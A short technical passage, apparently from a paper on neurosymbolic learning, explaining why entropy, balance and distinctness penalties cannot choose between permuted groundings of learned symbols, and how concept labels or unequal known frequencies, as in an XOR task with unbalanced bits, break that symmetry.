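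Many common training penalties fail for a different reason. They can discourage collapses by penalizing uncertain outputs, rewarding a network for using all values equally often, or requiring it to give different values to different digits. But permuting the values doesn't change any of these terms, so all groundings in an orbit score equally well on them.

A condition breaks a symmetry in favour of the intended grounding only if it is true of that grounding and false of its relabelled versions. Concept labels are the obvious source of such conditions, but known frequencies can also provide them, as in the XOR task with unbalanced bits. But if ones and zeros are equally common, the correct and the backwards detector both match the known frequencies, and the symmetry remains.
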